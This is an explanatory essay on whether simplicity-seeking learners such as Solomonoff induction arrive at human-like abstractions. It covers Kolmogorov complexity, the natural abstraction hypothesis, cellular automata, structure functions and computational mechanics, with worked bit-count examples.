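# Whether simplicity-seeking learners discover the same abstractions humans use

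## What does the question mean?

A simplicity-seeking learner is a predictor that favours models with short descriptions among those that fit its data. People understand the world through abstractions such as trees, pressure, money and other people, each of which leaves out almost everything about the underlying atoms. A simplicity-seeking learner might arrive at the same abstractions, or it might predict just as well with variables that no human would recognise. Information theory, statistical physics, philosophy and machine learning all bear on which happens, and when.

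In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, the best-known form of the question is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). In an AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he remarked that human goals mostly concern things like trees and windows, and hardly ever the quantum fields that make them up. If an AI system's model of the world contains variables for those things, people can try to specify what they want in terms of those variables. Otherwise, someone has to work out a translation first.

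### Prediction as compression

Any predictor that assigns probabilities can also be used to compress data. If it gives an outcome probability p, recording that outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

A receiver who reads a stream of bits must be able to tell where each code word ends, so no code word may be the beginning of another. The words 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, so the stream 0111100 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0. The condition limits how many short words a code can have, because a word of length l rules out every longer word that starts with it, which is a fraction 2^−l of the words at each greater length. Kraft's inequality, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) treats as fundamental to the subject, states that these fractions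 must add up to no more than 1, and that any list of lengths that meets this limit has a code. Probabilities also add up to 1, so a word of length l corresponds to a probability of 2^−l, and a probability p to a word of length log 1/p.

The table compares three predictors with different beliefs about a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Its last column shows how many bits each predictor needs to encode 1,000 tosses, 900 of which are heads.

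| Believed chance of heads | Cost of a head (bits) | Cost of a tail (bits) | Cost of 1,000 tosses (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 469 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 677 |

(Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender can encode long runs of tosses together.) The predictor with the correct belief uses the fewest bits. An overconfident predictor uses almost none for each head, but so many for each tail that the total rises by 208 bits. Searching for the shortest description of the data is therefore the same as searching for the model that gave the data the highest probability, once the bits needed to describe the model are also counted.

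The predictor with the correct belief uses an average of 0.469 bits per toss, which is the coin's **entropy**. For a variable X whose outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy H(X) is the sum of p log 1/p over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that no code can use fewer bits than the entropy on average, and that the best code comes within one bit of it.

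**Mutual information** measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average number of bits needed to write down Y for someone who already knows X. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin and misreports one toss in ten. The toss has one bit of entropy, and 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, so the report provides 0.531 bits of information about the toss. Mutual information is symmetric, so the toss provides just as much information about the report.

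### The shortest description of a single object

Entropy is a property of a source, not of any single thing the source produces. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of the set of all strings 9,999,999,999,999,999 bits long. If every string is equally likely, a message that picks one out needs that many bits on average. But the string of all ones can be described in about 55 bits, enough to write its length in binary and add an instruction to repeat "1".

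The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer and then halts. A short fixed program can generate the first million binary digits of π, even though they look patternless, with about 30 more bits to specify where to stop. Most strings produced by flipping a fair coin can't be shortened much, because there are too few short programs. At most one in 1,024 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

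This definition has two limits. First, K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant. For example, a Java program can be turned into a Lisp program by adding a translator, whose length is the same for every x. The constant is negligible for very long data. For short data, it can exceed the difference in length between two rival descriptions, and then which one is simpler depends on the choice of language. Second, no program can compute K(x) for every x. A search may find shorter and shorter programs for an object, but in general there is no way to tell whether the last one found is the shortest.

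Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a theory of prediction in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents it as a way to reconcile Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations with Occam's advice to keep only the simplest. **Solomonoff induction** keeps every program that reproduces the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. For example, "repeat 01 forever" and "print 01 five times, then print ones" both fit the data 0101010101. If the second program is ten bits longer, it gets 1/1,024 of the first program's weight, so the method predicts that the next digit is almost certainly 0.

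Grünwald and Vitányi quote a theorem that shows how good such predictions are. The universal distribution, which gives each x the probability 2^−K(x), never falls below any computable distribution f by more than a factor of about 2^K(f). The universal predictor therefore needs more bits to encode the data than a predictor that knew the true rule from the start, but the excess is at most the length of the rule, plus a constant. On a million tosses of the biased coin, the excess is the few dozen or few hundred bits it takes to write "independent tosses, nine in ten heads", against a total of some 469,000. The theorem covers only predictions, whereas the question about abstractions concerns how a program computes them. Two programs can make identical predictions even if one computes with temperatures and the other with molecules.

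A **two-part code** splits a description into a model and the data given the model. For 1,000 coin tosses with 900 heads, stating the number of heads takes about ten bits, and recording the individual tosses given that number takes another 469. The number of heads is the model, which holds the structure, and the rest is noise. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the ideal split as one that separates the meaningful information in an object from the accidental information.

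### Detail and high-level variables

A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules. The *detail* of this system, its full low-level state, consists of six numbers for every molecule, three for position and three for velocity. Temperature, pressure and the number of molecules are *high-level variables*, meaning functions of the detail that keep some information and discard the rest. The map from the detail to these variables is a *coarse-graining*, and it gives the same few values for an enormous number of different low-level states.

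Infinitely many such maps exist, and most are useless. The average height of every thousandth molecule is also a function of the detail, but it predicts almost nothing about the gas a moment later. Wentworth explains what sets temperature apart using an idealised gas of balls that bounce around a box without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box never change, but the motion of the balls is chaotic. Each collision roughly doubles the error in an observer's estimate of a ball's direction, and thirty doublings turn a nanometre into about a metre. An observer who began with any uncertainty soon knows only the conserved quantities, which are the ones in the ideal gas law.

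Nothing in this box is random, however. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth, asked him why anyone in a deterministic world would be uncertain about anything. Wentworth answered that observers don't receive all the information about the world. Two slightly different arrangements of balls never evolve into the same arrangement, but a ruler gives the same reading for both. Wentworth models this with a binary number whose first ten digits the observer can see. At each step, those ten digits come to depend on one more digit of the starting value, so after ninety steps they depend on a hundred, most of which the observer never saw. The observer couldn't have recorded everything at the start either, because a body made of thousands of moles of atoms cannot store the state of all the other atoms in the universe. Whether detail counts as random therefore depends on the learner's instruments and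 memory as well as on the physics. Solomonoff induction has unlimited memory and computing time, unlike a brain or a neural network.

Detail can be lost over distance as well as through chaos. Engineers can treat a resistor as a component that obeys V = IR and ignore the motion of its molecules because, once the voltage and current are fixed, that motion is independent of the molecular motion in a far-off part of the circuit. Noise in between has removed any other connection. Similarly, anyone who wants to predict the other gears in a gearbox needs only one number from a given gear, its angle of rotation.

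### Worlds made of cells

Real gases are hard to reason about exactly, so theorists often use cellular automata instead. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states, and a rule that sets every cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest family, the cells form a row, each is 0 or 1, and a cell's only neighbours are the two beside it. Three such cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

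The most famous automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Its cells lie on a square grid and are either live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live and otherwise dies; a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. This rule produces shapes that stay still, shapes that blink, and the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal after four steps. Enthusiasts have used streams of gliders as signals and built working computers inside the grid.

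In Life, the detail is the state of every cell, and "a glider here, heading south-east" is a high-level description of it. Listing every cell in a 100-by-100 patch that contains only a glider takes 10,000 bits. The high-level description takes about 13 bits for the glider's position and another 4 for its heading and phase, plus a one-off definition of a glider. Forecasting also takes less computation. The glider moves ten cells along its diagonal in 40 steps, so someone who knows this can skip the 400,000 cell updates that the rule would require. The shortcut fails as soon as the glider runs into something, after which one needs either the rule or a catalogue of collisions.

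Some philosophers use savings of this kind to judge what exists. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) began a tradition that links the reality of a pattern to the compressibility of data. Martínez, working in that tradition, derives a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another as input. On such a view, gliders are as real as cells, but that does not mean every learner will notice them.

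### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's hypothesis joins three claims, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* lists separately:

- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself captures the information that is relevant far away.
- *Convergence.* A wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.
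- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as experimental questions and convergence as a more mathematical one, where the hope is to prove theorems about which learners find which summaries.

Abstractability is the best supported of the three claims. Billions of things might affect the speed of a sled on a slope, even the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. Science could hardly work if this were not so. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023) call some version of the claim uncontentious.

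Learners could each use good summaries of a system without converging on the same ones. Lang, Jenner and Chan give the example of a gear that has both a speed of rotation and a temperature. A learner might track the two separately or track a weighted sum of them. Since the weights can vary smoothly, there is a continuous family of summaries, each of which keeps slightly different information. Convergence requires that learners settle on a roughly discrete set of variables from this continuum, and that different learners' selections from the set overlap.

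Learners with different goals may also form different abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a thought experiment in which players move a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels and flip their colours. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central 4-by-4 square. Both see the same grid and are limited to a short program, so the first will presumably divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into rim and centre. In a reply to the post, a defender of the hypothesis conceded that narrow or weak agents may use different subsets of the natural abstractions, but maintained that capable, general-purpose agents in the same environment should converge even when their goals differ, and that the hypothesis would be refuted if they did not.

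The game is a poor stand-in for physics, because no pixel ever affects another and "far away" has no meaning on the grid. The halves and rims come entirely from the scoring rules. The game does show that categories can come from an agent's goals rather than from the world. A pure predictor scored only on description length is free of that influence, which is one reason to ask the question about simplicity-seeking learners rather than agents in general.

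Convergence could also hold without human-compatibility. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares learners to sharks and dolphins, which evolved nearly the same shape from very different ancestors because both had to move fast through water. Octopuses hunt in the same sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like either. Learners may likewise agree because they share a design, a kind of sensor or a training method, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about what a differently built mind would do. Image classifiers show how the abstractions that learners share might differ from human ones. Standard classifiers label ordinary photographs much as people do, but a change to the pixels that a person can barely see can make a network label an apple as a toaster with high confidence, so the variable it uses for apples is not quite the human one. Advanced systems might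 also converge on summaries with too many dimensions for a human brain to hold.

It is unsettled how wide the "wide variety of learners" should be. According to Lang, Jenner and Chan, Wentworth's working answer in 2023 was distributed systems produced by local selection pressures, a description that fits brains and trained neural networks. Solomonoff induction does not obviously belong to that class, because no selection process produced it and no shortage of resources forces it to summarise anything. There are theorems about when two learners must share variables, but their conditions need checking case by case.

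### Three tests for a learner

Put to one learner at a time, the question comes down to three tests.

*Does the learner recover high-level variables?* A learner can be said to recover a variable if it uses the variable to make predictions, or if a short and simple calculation can extract the variable from its internal state. This standard is more useful than counting every variable that could be calculated from what the learner stores. A learner that merely stores a complete list of molecular velocities would meet that looser standard for temperature, and for every other function of the list.

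*Does the learner treat the detail as random?* In a two-part code, this is the question of which part each bit belongs to. For the gas, a learner passes if it gives the molecules a probability distribution that depends only on quantities such as temperature and volume, and encodes whatever it needs to record about them with a code length equal to that distribution's entropy. It could recover the temperature and still fail if it also computed every trajectory. It could also err in the other direction by treating something people care about as noise, as a crude photograph compressor might do with the small print on a sign.

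*Does the learner model embedded computations?* An embedded computation is a program or simulation that runs on part of the world being predicted, such as a chess program on a laptop inside the box of gas. Lang, Jenner and Chan describe several levels at which one can model a computer: the electrons moving through its chips, the voltages at various points that summarise the electrons, the idealised logical circuit that summarises the voltages, and the program above the circuit. A learner could in principle predict the screen from the electrons, but one that had found the program level would predict it from the rules of chess and the program's way of choosing moves. Computers are a harder case than gases because averages do not capture them. A single bit in memory can decide the next move, and a coarse-graining that kept only the laptop's temperature and mass would lose everything that matters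 about the game.

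## Does the shortest description of a world mention its high-level objects?

Solomonoff induction has enough compute to track every molecule, so only description length could lead it to use high-level variables. An ideal learner will find gliders, temperatures and trees if the shortest description of its world includes them, but otherwise simplicity alone gives it no reason to use them.

Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory behind AI alignment, argued in September 2025 that the shortest description of a world does mention its high-level objects. His argument starts from the fact that a short description avoids repeating shared information. A fair coin toss and an unreliable friend's report of it take one bit each but share 0.531 bits, so a good code records the pair in 1.469 bits. In general, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y). The parts of a large system also share information. Every cell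 of a dog contains dog DNA, for example, so a description can state the species once and then list only how each cell differs from what one would expect given the species.

High-level regularities can also shorten the description of how a world changes over time. If chemistry, evolution or economics follows simple laws of its own, a short program can generate the high-level history, and corrections can fill in the detail. When a regularity breaks down, as when a government falls or a star system's orbits shift, the description needs extra bits at that point, but if the regularity lasted long enough, using it still makes the whole description shorter.

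Ruthenis concluded that worlds with high-level regularities have shorter descriptions than worlds without them. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he also concluded that the shortest lossless description of the universe is a hierarchy of high-level variables, so a powerful enough compressor would discover that hierarchy.

A commenter replied that the argument fails if the lowest-level laws are very simple. Those laws and the initial conditions already generate the entire history, including high-level events, so adding the higher levels does not shorten the description.

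### A world of 1,000 cells

A cellular automaton makes it possible to count the bits. Take a ring of 1,000 cells, each 0 or 1, that runs for 10,000 steps under one of the 256 simplest rules. Writing out every cell takes 10 million bits. A program can regenerate all of them from the rule, which takes 8 bits, and the first row, which takes 1,000. (It also needs some tens of bits for the size of the ring, the number of steps and the instruction to apply the rule. The figures below leave these out.)

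Suppose the rule is number 110. It soon turns a random first row into a regular background crossed by small patterns that move at steady speeds and collide, like gliders in the Game of Life. A person watching would describe the history in terms of these patterns. The 1,008-bit description doesn't mention them, and adding a definition of them would make it longer, since the program already outputs each one in the right place.

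Rule 30, by contrast, turns a random first row into a jumble with no obvious moving objects. Ruthenis argued that in a world without stable high-level laws, the high-level history amounts to a random walk, which takes many bits to record. Under rule 30, the share of ones in a stretch of cells appears to wander at random, but the whole history still takes only 1,008 bits to describe. The world with glider-like patterns is no simpler than the world without them, so his first conclusion does not hold here either.

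High-level objects do shorten the description if the first row already contains them. If someone made the row by placing 20 gliders on the regular background, listing each glider's position and type would take about 13 bits, or 260 for all 20. Even with a couple of hundred bits to define the gliders, the total would be well under 1,000 bits.

The commenter wondered whether constant noise might change the conclusion, because structures that withstand noise would then be common. If each cell flips with a probability of 1% at every step, after the rule is applied, the flips add 0.0808 bits of entropy per cell update, or about 808,000 bits over 10 million updates.

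| What the description contains | Bits without noise | Bits with 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| The rule, the first row and any flips | 1,008 | 808,900 |
| The same, with a 200-bit definition of gliders | 1,208 | 809,100 |

No other vocabulary can give a noticeably shorter description. Anyone who knows the rule and has the full history can recover the flips by applying the rule to each row and comparing the result with the next row. A lossless description of the history therefore has to encode the flips too, which by Shannon's theorem takes at least their entropy on average. The same goes for the random first row. The second description in the table exceeds this minimum only by the 8 bits of the rule and the small overhead, so adding high-level variables could save at most that much.

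Even a durable structure doesn't help a learner predict the next row if the learner already has the current row. For example, a block of cells might repair itself after each flip and so store one bit for thousands of steps. That bit is a function of the current row, so it adds no information.

Ruthenis encountered a small version of the same problem in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025). Some high-level variables describe a whole without describing any of its parts. For two independent random bits, the simplest such variable is whether they differ, and neither bit alone gives any information about that. The two bits have an entropy of two bits, but a description that also lists whether they differ takes three. He called this a major inconvenience for his scheme. He tentatively suggested that such a variable may describe what type of system is present, in which case it belongs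 to the model and the third bit may not be double counting. But a type also has to save more bits than it takes to specify, and in the automaton the rule leaves no bits for a type to save.

All of this holds even if noise doesn't enter at each step. As *a philosophical kernel biting analytic bullets* points out, one can draw all the random numbers in advance and let everything else follow deterministically, as programmers sometimes do in simulations. The flips then become part of the initial conditions. The factual question is whether a world's complexity keeps growing with time, as it does in the noisy ring, at about 81 bits per step.

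Quantum mechanics may give our world this property. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. Ruthenis noted that the full set of branches could have a very short description, and that most of the bits in a description of our surroundings would then identify our branch. The bits that identify our branch correspond to the flips.

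### Can later structure compress the beginning?

Ruthenis tried to answer the objection by appealing to initial conditions. The uneven spread of matter in the early universe determined where galaxies formed. Even if the earliest state looked like chaos, one could specify it by describing a later, more orderly state, giving its date and running the laws of physics backwards. Structure at any time would then shorten the description of the earliest state.

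He soon saw that this proves too little. A description needs only one moment that is easy to state, because the laws determine the rest, so every other moment can be disordered without making the description longer. A theorem in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) makes this precise. If a deterministic law is reversible, applying it changes the Kolmogorov complexity of a state by at most the length of the law, plus a constant. Running it for 10,000 steps adds about 20 bits to specify the number of steps. A state with a short description therefore has short descriptions at every other time, however disordered it looks, and choosing the best moment to describe shortens the description very little.

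His other reply was that nobody can write down the initial state exactly. If positions are real numbers with endless digits, a description must cut them off somewhere, and in a chaotic system the missing digits soon matter. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, work out how many digits a forecast needs. If each reading has k bits and errors grow by a factor of 2^λ between readings, getting the reading at step N right takes about k + λN bits of the initial value. With ten-bit readings and errors that double each time, 1,000 readings require 1,010 bits at the start, far fewer than the 10,000 bits needed to list them. If errors grew by a factor of 2^12 between readings, the initial value would need 12,010 bits, and the list would be shorter.

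In a chaotic system, the initial state must be specified with more bits the longer the history runs. As in Wentworth's example of the binary number, digits from beyond the cut-off keep becoming relevant, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Ebtekar and Hutter study coarse-grainings for which this works exactly. They divide the possible states into cells, and the chance of moving from one cell to another is the fraction of the first cell that the exact law carries into the second. The exact law is deterministic, but the law for cells is random and depends only on the current cell. Such coarse-grainings exist in simple model systems, but it is an open problem when a realistic system has one, even approximately.

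Finite precision thus turns a deterministic world into something like the noisy ring. But the learner still has no reason to mention gliders, because the law and the incoming digits already describe everything. Ruthenis therefore added that many fine details in the distant past had to line up for a particular high-level object to arise. Mentioning the object might reveal more bits about those details than it takes to describe the object.

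Probability theory limits how much mentioning a high-level object can shorten the description of a world. Let P(A) be the share of histories in which some fact A holds, when the laws are fixed and the initial digits are random. A learner that knows A can ignore the histories in which A is false, which shortens its code for the actual history by log 1/P(A) bits. If galaxies form from nearly every starting point, saying that they form saves almost nothing. A fact that holds in one history in 1,024 saves ten bits, so including it shortens the total description only if the learner can state it in fewer than ten.

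Few histories contain facts that save many more bits than they take to state. A fact that takes L bits to state and saves k bits more than that has probability 2^−(L+k). By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^−L for all statements in the code add up to at most 1, so the chance that at least one fact with a net saving of k bits or more is true is at most 2^−k. For a net saving of 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. An arrangement of galaxies may determine thousands of bits about the early universe, as Ruthenis supposed, but specifying that arrangement among all the equally likely ones takes about as many bits.

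The limit applies only to a typical starting state. Our universe seems to have begun in a very untypical one, with its matter spread almost evenly. The shortest description would presumably include a short statement of this, because it would save an enormous number of bits. But that statement describes only the beginning, and it does not require the learner to represent the trees or people that come later.

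### Structure and noise in a two-part code

Almost all of the 808,900 bits in the noisy ring are noise, so a defender of high-level variables could object that abstractions should show up in the remaining bits, not in the total length. The same commenter raised this possibility. Andrei Kolmogorov had proposed a way to separate the noise from the rest, and Bédard and Bergeron base a definition of emergence on it.

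In this approach, a model of a string x is a finite set S that contains x. A description of x first specifies S, which takes K(S) bits, and then gives the position of x in a list of the members of S, which takes log |S| bits. If S contains every string of the same length as x, it is easy to describe, but the second part has to specify everything else about x. If S contains only x, the second part takes no bits, but S is as hard to describe as x.

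The **Kolmogorov structure function** covers everything in between. For each number of bits α, it gives the size of the smallest set that contains x and has a description no longer than α:

h(α) = min { log |S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

The model can always use one more bit to record the next digit of x's position in the list, which halves the set. This trivial improvement leaves the total length unchanged, and on a graph the function falls with a slope of −1. A steeper drop means the extra bits captured a real regularity. For the 1,000 coin tosses with 900 heads, using a few bits to record the number of heads cuts the second part from 1,000 bits to under 470.

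The total K(S) + log |S| eventually falls to K(x), up to a small logarithmic term, and can go no lower. The simplest set at which this happens is the **algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic**. It captures all the regularities in x, and nothing distinguishes x from its other members. Its description length is the **sophistication** of x. Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd arrived at nearly the same quantity from physics and called it **effective complexity**. Both measures are low for a string of all ones, which has no noise and hardly any structure, and for a typical string of coin tosses, which is all noise.

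For the ring without noise, the best simple model is the set of all histories that rule 110 can produce. Stating the rule takes 8 bits plus overhead, and picking out one history takes 1,000 bits for the first row. The structure function falls from 10 million to 1,000 almost at once, then follows the slope of −1 to the end. With noise, the model must also include the 1% flip rate, and picking out one history takes about 809,000 bits. Neither model includes gliders. The commenter similarly concluded that if the laws of physics are simple and the initial conditions are unstructured, the minimal sufficient statistic contains the laws and little else.

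An ideal learner that sees everything treats some of the detail as random, but not the same detail a person would. It counts the law as structure and the first row and the flips as noise, whereas a person would count the gliders as structure and the exact cells around them as noise.

### Several drops as levels of emergence

A structure function may have more than one steep drop. Bédard and Bergeron propose this as a definition of emergence, the appearance of new properties in a system with many parts. Each drop marks a model that captures some regularities in the data and leaves the others for more complex models. In their account, emergent levels are properties of the data and do not depend on anyone's judgement of what is novel.

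They prove three results about these partial models, all up to logarithmic terms. A short program can compute each model from the data, so the model contains almost nothing but information about the data. The height of a drop equals the amount of regularity that the new model explains and the previous one missed. A more complex model contains most of the information in the simpler ones, so the levels form a nested series. An earlier theorem shows that for every shape the general constraints on the function allow, some string has a function close to that shape, so strings with many drops exist.

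The main example is a simulated gas. Particles start at pseudorandom places on a square grid, move in straight lines, bounce off the walls and pass through one another. The data record how many particles are on each site at each step. One model includes the size of the grid, the number of particles, the number of steps and the rules of motion, and treats the starting positions as noise. A slightly simpler model replaces the number of steps with an upper limit. The starting positions came from a pseudorandom number generator, which is a short program, so a more complex model that includes this program produces another drop in description length. If someone typed in the generator's seed (its starting number) and the seed is long enough, a model that also includes which keys the typist tends to press could produce yet another drop.

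These levels are not the ones a physicist would list, such as pressure or temperature. The later ones explain where the data came from, not what the particles do as a group. This is partly because the function goes through models from shortest to longest, and in a world with simple laws the exact laws may be shorter than any useful theory of its larger objects. The rule of the ring takes 8 bits, while a catalogue of its gliders and their collisions might take hundreds. By the time the function reaches models of that size, the rule has already explained everything that can be explained. A theory of trees would likewise need far more bits than the equations of physics. High-level theories can produce drops of their own only if explaining the data with the exact laws takes many bits.

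### A learner that sees only part of the world

Real data usually are like that, because nobody records every particle. Bédard and Bergeron consider a chaotic system measured at long intervals. When errors grow so much between measurements that a forecast would need more digits than the measurements contain, the measurements look like independent draws from all the states with the same energy and other conserved quantities. This assumes the ergodic hypothesis, that the system visits all such states evenly over time. A model that gives the conserved quantities and treats the rest as noise is then sufficient. Energy therefore appears in a shortest description, and the molecular detail is random as far as the data can show.

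Even so, an ideal learner can use a high-level variable without having a separate term for it. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists who see the Game of Life only through two sensors, A and B. A signal at A is followed by one at B more often than it would be if the two were independent, so the scientists suppose that some object travels between the sensors. They call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five live cells. They also train a model that turns random bits into sensor readings, and it reproduces the pattern's surprising frequency.

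A very short program could do the same for two sensors on the noisy ring. It would list all 2^1000 possible first rows, apply the rule and the noise to each, weight each resulting history by how well it fits the readings so far, and average the histories' predictions using those weights. If gliders carry signals from A to B, the average will reflect that. But the program contains only the rule, the noise rate, the positions of the sensors and an instruction to average. Someone who already knew what a glider was could search the hidden rows for gliders, but nothing in the program distinguishes them from other patterns.

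The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, so no physical learner could run this program. Unlike the ideal learner, a learner with limited computing power has a reason to look for shortcuts.

Which description is shortest also depends on the amount of data, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a learner receives a thermometer reading from a cooling cup of tea every minute for an hour. A formula with a starting temperature, a room temperature and a rate of cooling might take a hundred bits. A program that predicts the readings from molecules has to specify the laws of physics, the cup, the tea and the thermometer. This would take far more bits than it could save in describing sixty readings, so the high-level description is the shortest. With more readings, further regularities become worth including, such as the draught when someone opens the door, and the structure function can acquire several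 drops that do resemble levels of explanation. Bédard and Bergeron make a similar point about friction. Classical mechanics takes the coefficients of friction as given, but with precise enough observations, a larger model could explain them through the interactions of molecules.

Ruthenis's second conclusion is therefore more plausible for a compressor given ordinary records of the world, such as text, than for one given the whole world. His own example was compressing the Pile, a large collection of text. Even there, the high-level description might not stay the shortest as data accumulate. The commenter observed that if the unseen digits of the initial state came from a simple rule, an ideal learner given only coarse readings could work out the rule and recover the exact state of every particle. Whether unseen detail is truly patternless or only looks that way, as with the pseudorandom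 gas, depends on the world and cannot be determined in advance from a preference for short descriptions.

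## When does a summary predict as well as the full detail?

An ideal learner that sees the whole world can describe it without referring to gliders. Most predictors see only a stream of partial observations and must choose at each moment how much of the past to remember. Computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics that James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in 1989, gives a way to find the least a predictor must remember to make the best possible forecasts.

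### Grouping pasts by their futures

Suppose a source emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that a 0 is always followed by a 1. After 1101, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it is after 0111. After 1110, it is certain to be 1. Only the last symbol helps predict the next one, so a forecaster can forget the rest without predicting any worse.

The general theory covers any source whose statistics stay the same over time. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all possible futures of any length. Each class of equivalent pasts is a **causal state**. The source above has two causal states, the pasts that end in 1 and the pasts that end in 0. A source's **epsilon-machine** consists of its causal states and the probabilities of each symbol and each move between states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, a property that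 *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls unifilarity. A forecaster can therefore update the state from each new symbol without rereading earlier ones.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal states are the smallest summary of the past that predicts optimally. A summary that lumps together two pasts with different futures must give both the same forecast, an average of the two correct ones, which increases the average log loss. For example, a forecaster who ignores the last symbol of the source above can do no better than give 0 a one-in-three chance every time, for an average loss of 0.918 bits per symbol instead of 0.667. So an optimal summary never merges pasts from different causal states. It can split a causal state, for example by remembering the last two symbols instead of one, but splitting never reduces the memory it needs. Any other optimal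 summary of the same size is the same as the causal states with different labels, apart from pasts that have probability zero.

It follows that anyone can calculate the causal state from the memory of any optimal predictor, whatever form that memory takes. But the calculation may be long, and a learner has recovered a variable in a useful sense only if the calculation is short.

### Memory and noise

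The **statistical complexity** of a source is the entropy of its causal states, which is the average number of bits an optimal predictor has to remember. The **entropy rate** is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about each new symbol. The source with no double 0s spends two thirds of its time in the state that follows a 1 and one third in the state that follows a 0, so its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits. Its next symbol is a fair coin toss two thirds of the time and certain otherwise, so its entropy rate is 2/3 bit per symbol, as *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) reports. A fair coin has only one causal state because every past gives the same forecast, so its statistical complexity is zero and its entropy rate is one bit per symbol.

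| Source | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Information the past gives about the future (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No two 0s in a row | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| 1s only in runs of even length | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The last column gives the excess entropy, which is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. It can be smaller than the statistical complexity, as *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) shows for the source with no double 0s. A predictor of that source has to store 0.918 bits, but the past provides only 0.252 bits of information about the future.

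The source in the bottom row tosses a fair coin to choose between emitting a 0 and emitting a pair of 1s. Predicting its output requires knowing whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell, because a run of 1s can be longer than that. An optimal predictor therefore has to track a causal state that no single observation shows.

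Like sophistication, statistical complexity is zero for pure noise. But it measures how much information a predictor must store while it runs, not the length of the predictor's description. If a source repeats a fixed pattern of 1,024 symbols forever, its predictor must track its position in the pattern, which takes ten bits whether the pattern is a single 1 among 0s or the result of 1,024 coin tosses. Describing the first pattern takes a few dozen bits, while describing the coin tosses takes about 1,024. A simplicity-seeking learner penalizes description length, so with only a little data from the random pattern, its best model would not yet contain the causal states.

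### Putting a price on memory

Exact prediction can take a lot of memory for little benefit. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, let a learner trade one against the other by choosing the summary R that minimises

I(past; R) + β · I(past; future | R)

The first term is the number of bits R contains about the past. The second is the information about the future that R omits. β sets how many extra bits of memory the learner will use to avoid losing one bit of information about the future. As β grows without limit, the best summary becomes the causal states. When β is small, the gain in prediction doesn't justify the extra memory, so the learner puts every past into a single state.

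For the source with no double 0s, remembering the last symbol costs 0.918 bits and ignoring it loses 0.252 bits of foresight. A learner that has to do one or the other will remember the symbol only if β is above 0.918/0.252, or about 3.65. Below that, it models the source as a biased coin that lands on 1 two times in three, and the ban on double 0s becomes part of the noise. (Still and Crutchfield also allow summaries that assign a past to a state only with some probability, so some memory can pay for itself at a lower β.)

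Their main example is a binary source with infinitely many causal states. The task was to forecast the next two symbols from the previous five, which six states are enough to do perfectly. As they raised β in small steps, the single state split into more and more states.

| States in the model | Memory (bits) | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
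| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Still and Crutchfield regard three states as a good compromise. Two of them match the most distinctive forecasts and the third pools the rest, so the learner ignores differences between pasts whose futures are nearly alike. Not every source has such a compromise. In a periodic sequence, removing one bit of memory loses exactly one bit of predictive information, so no intermediate model saves more than it loses. With a fair coin, past flips don't help predict future ones, so there is no trade-off between memory and prediction.

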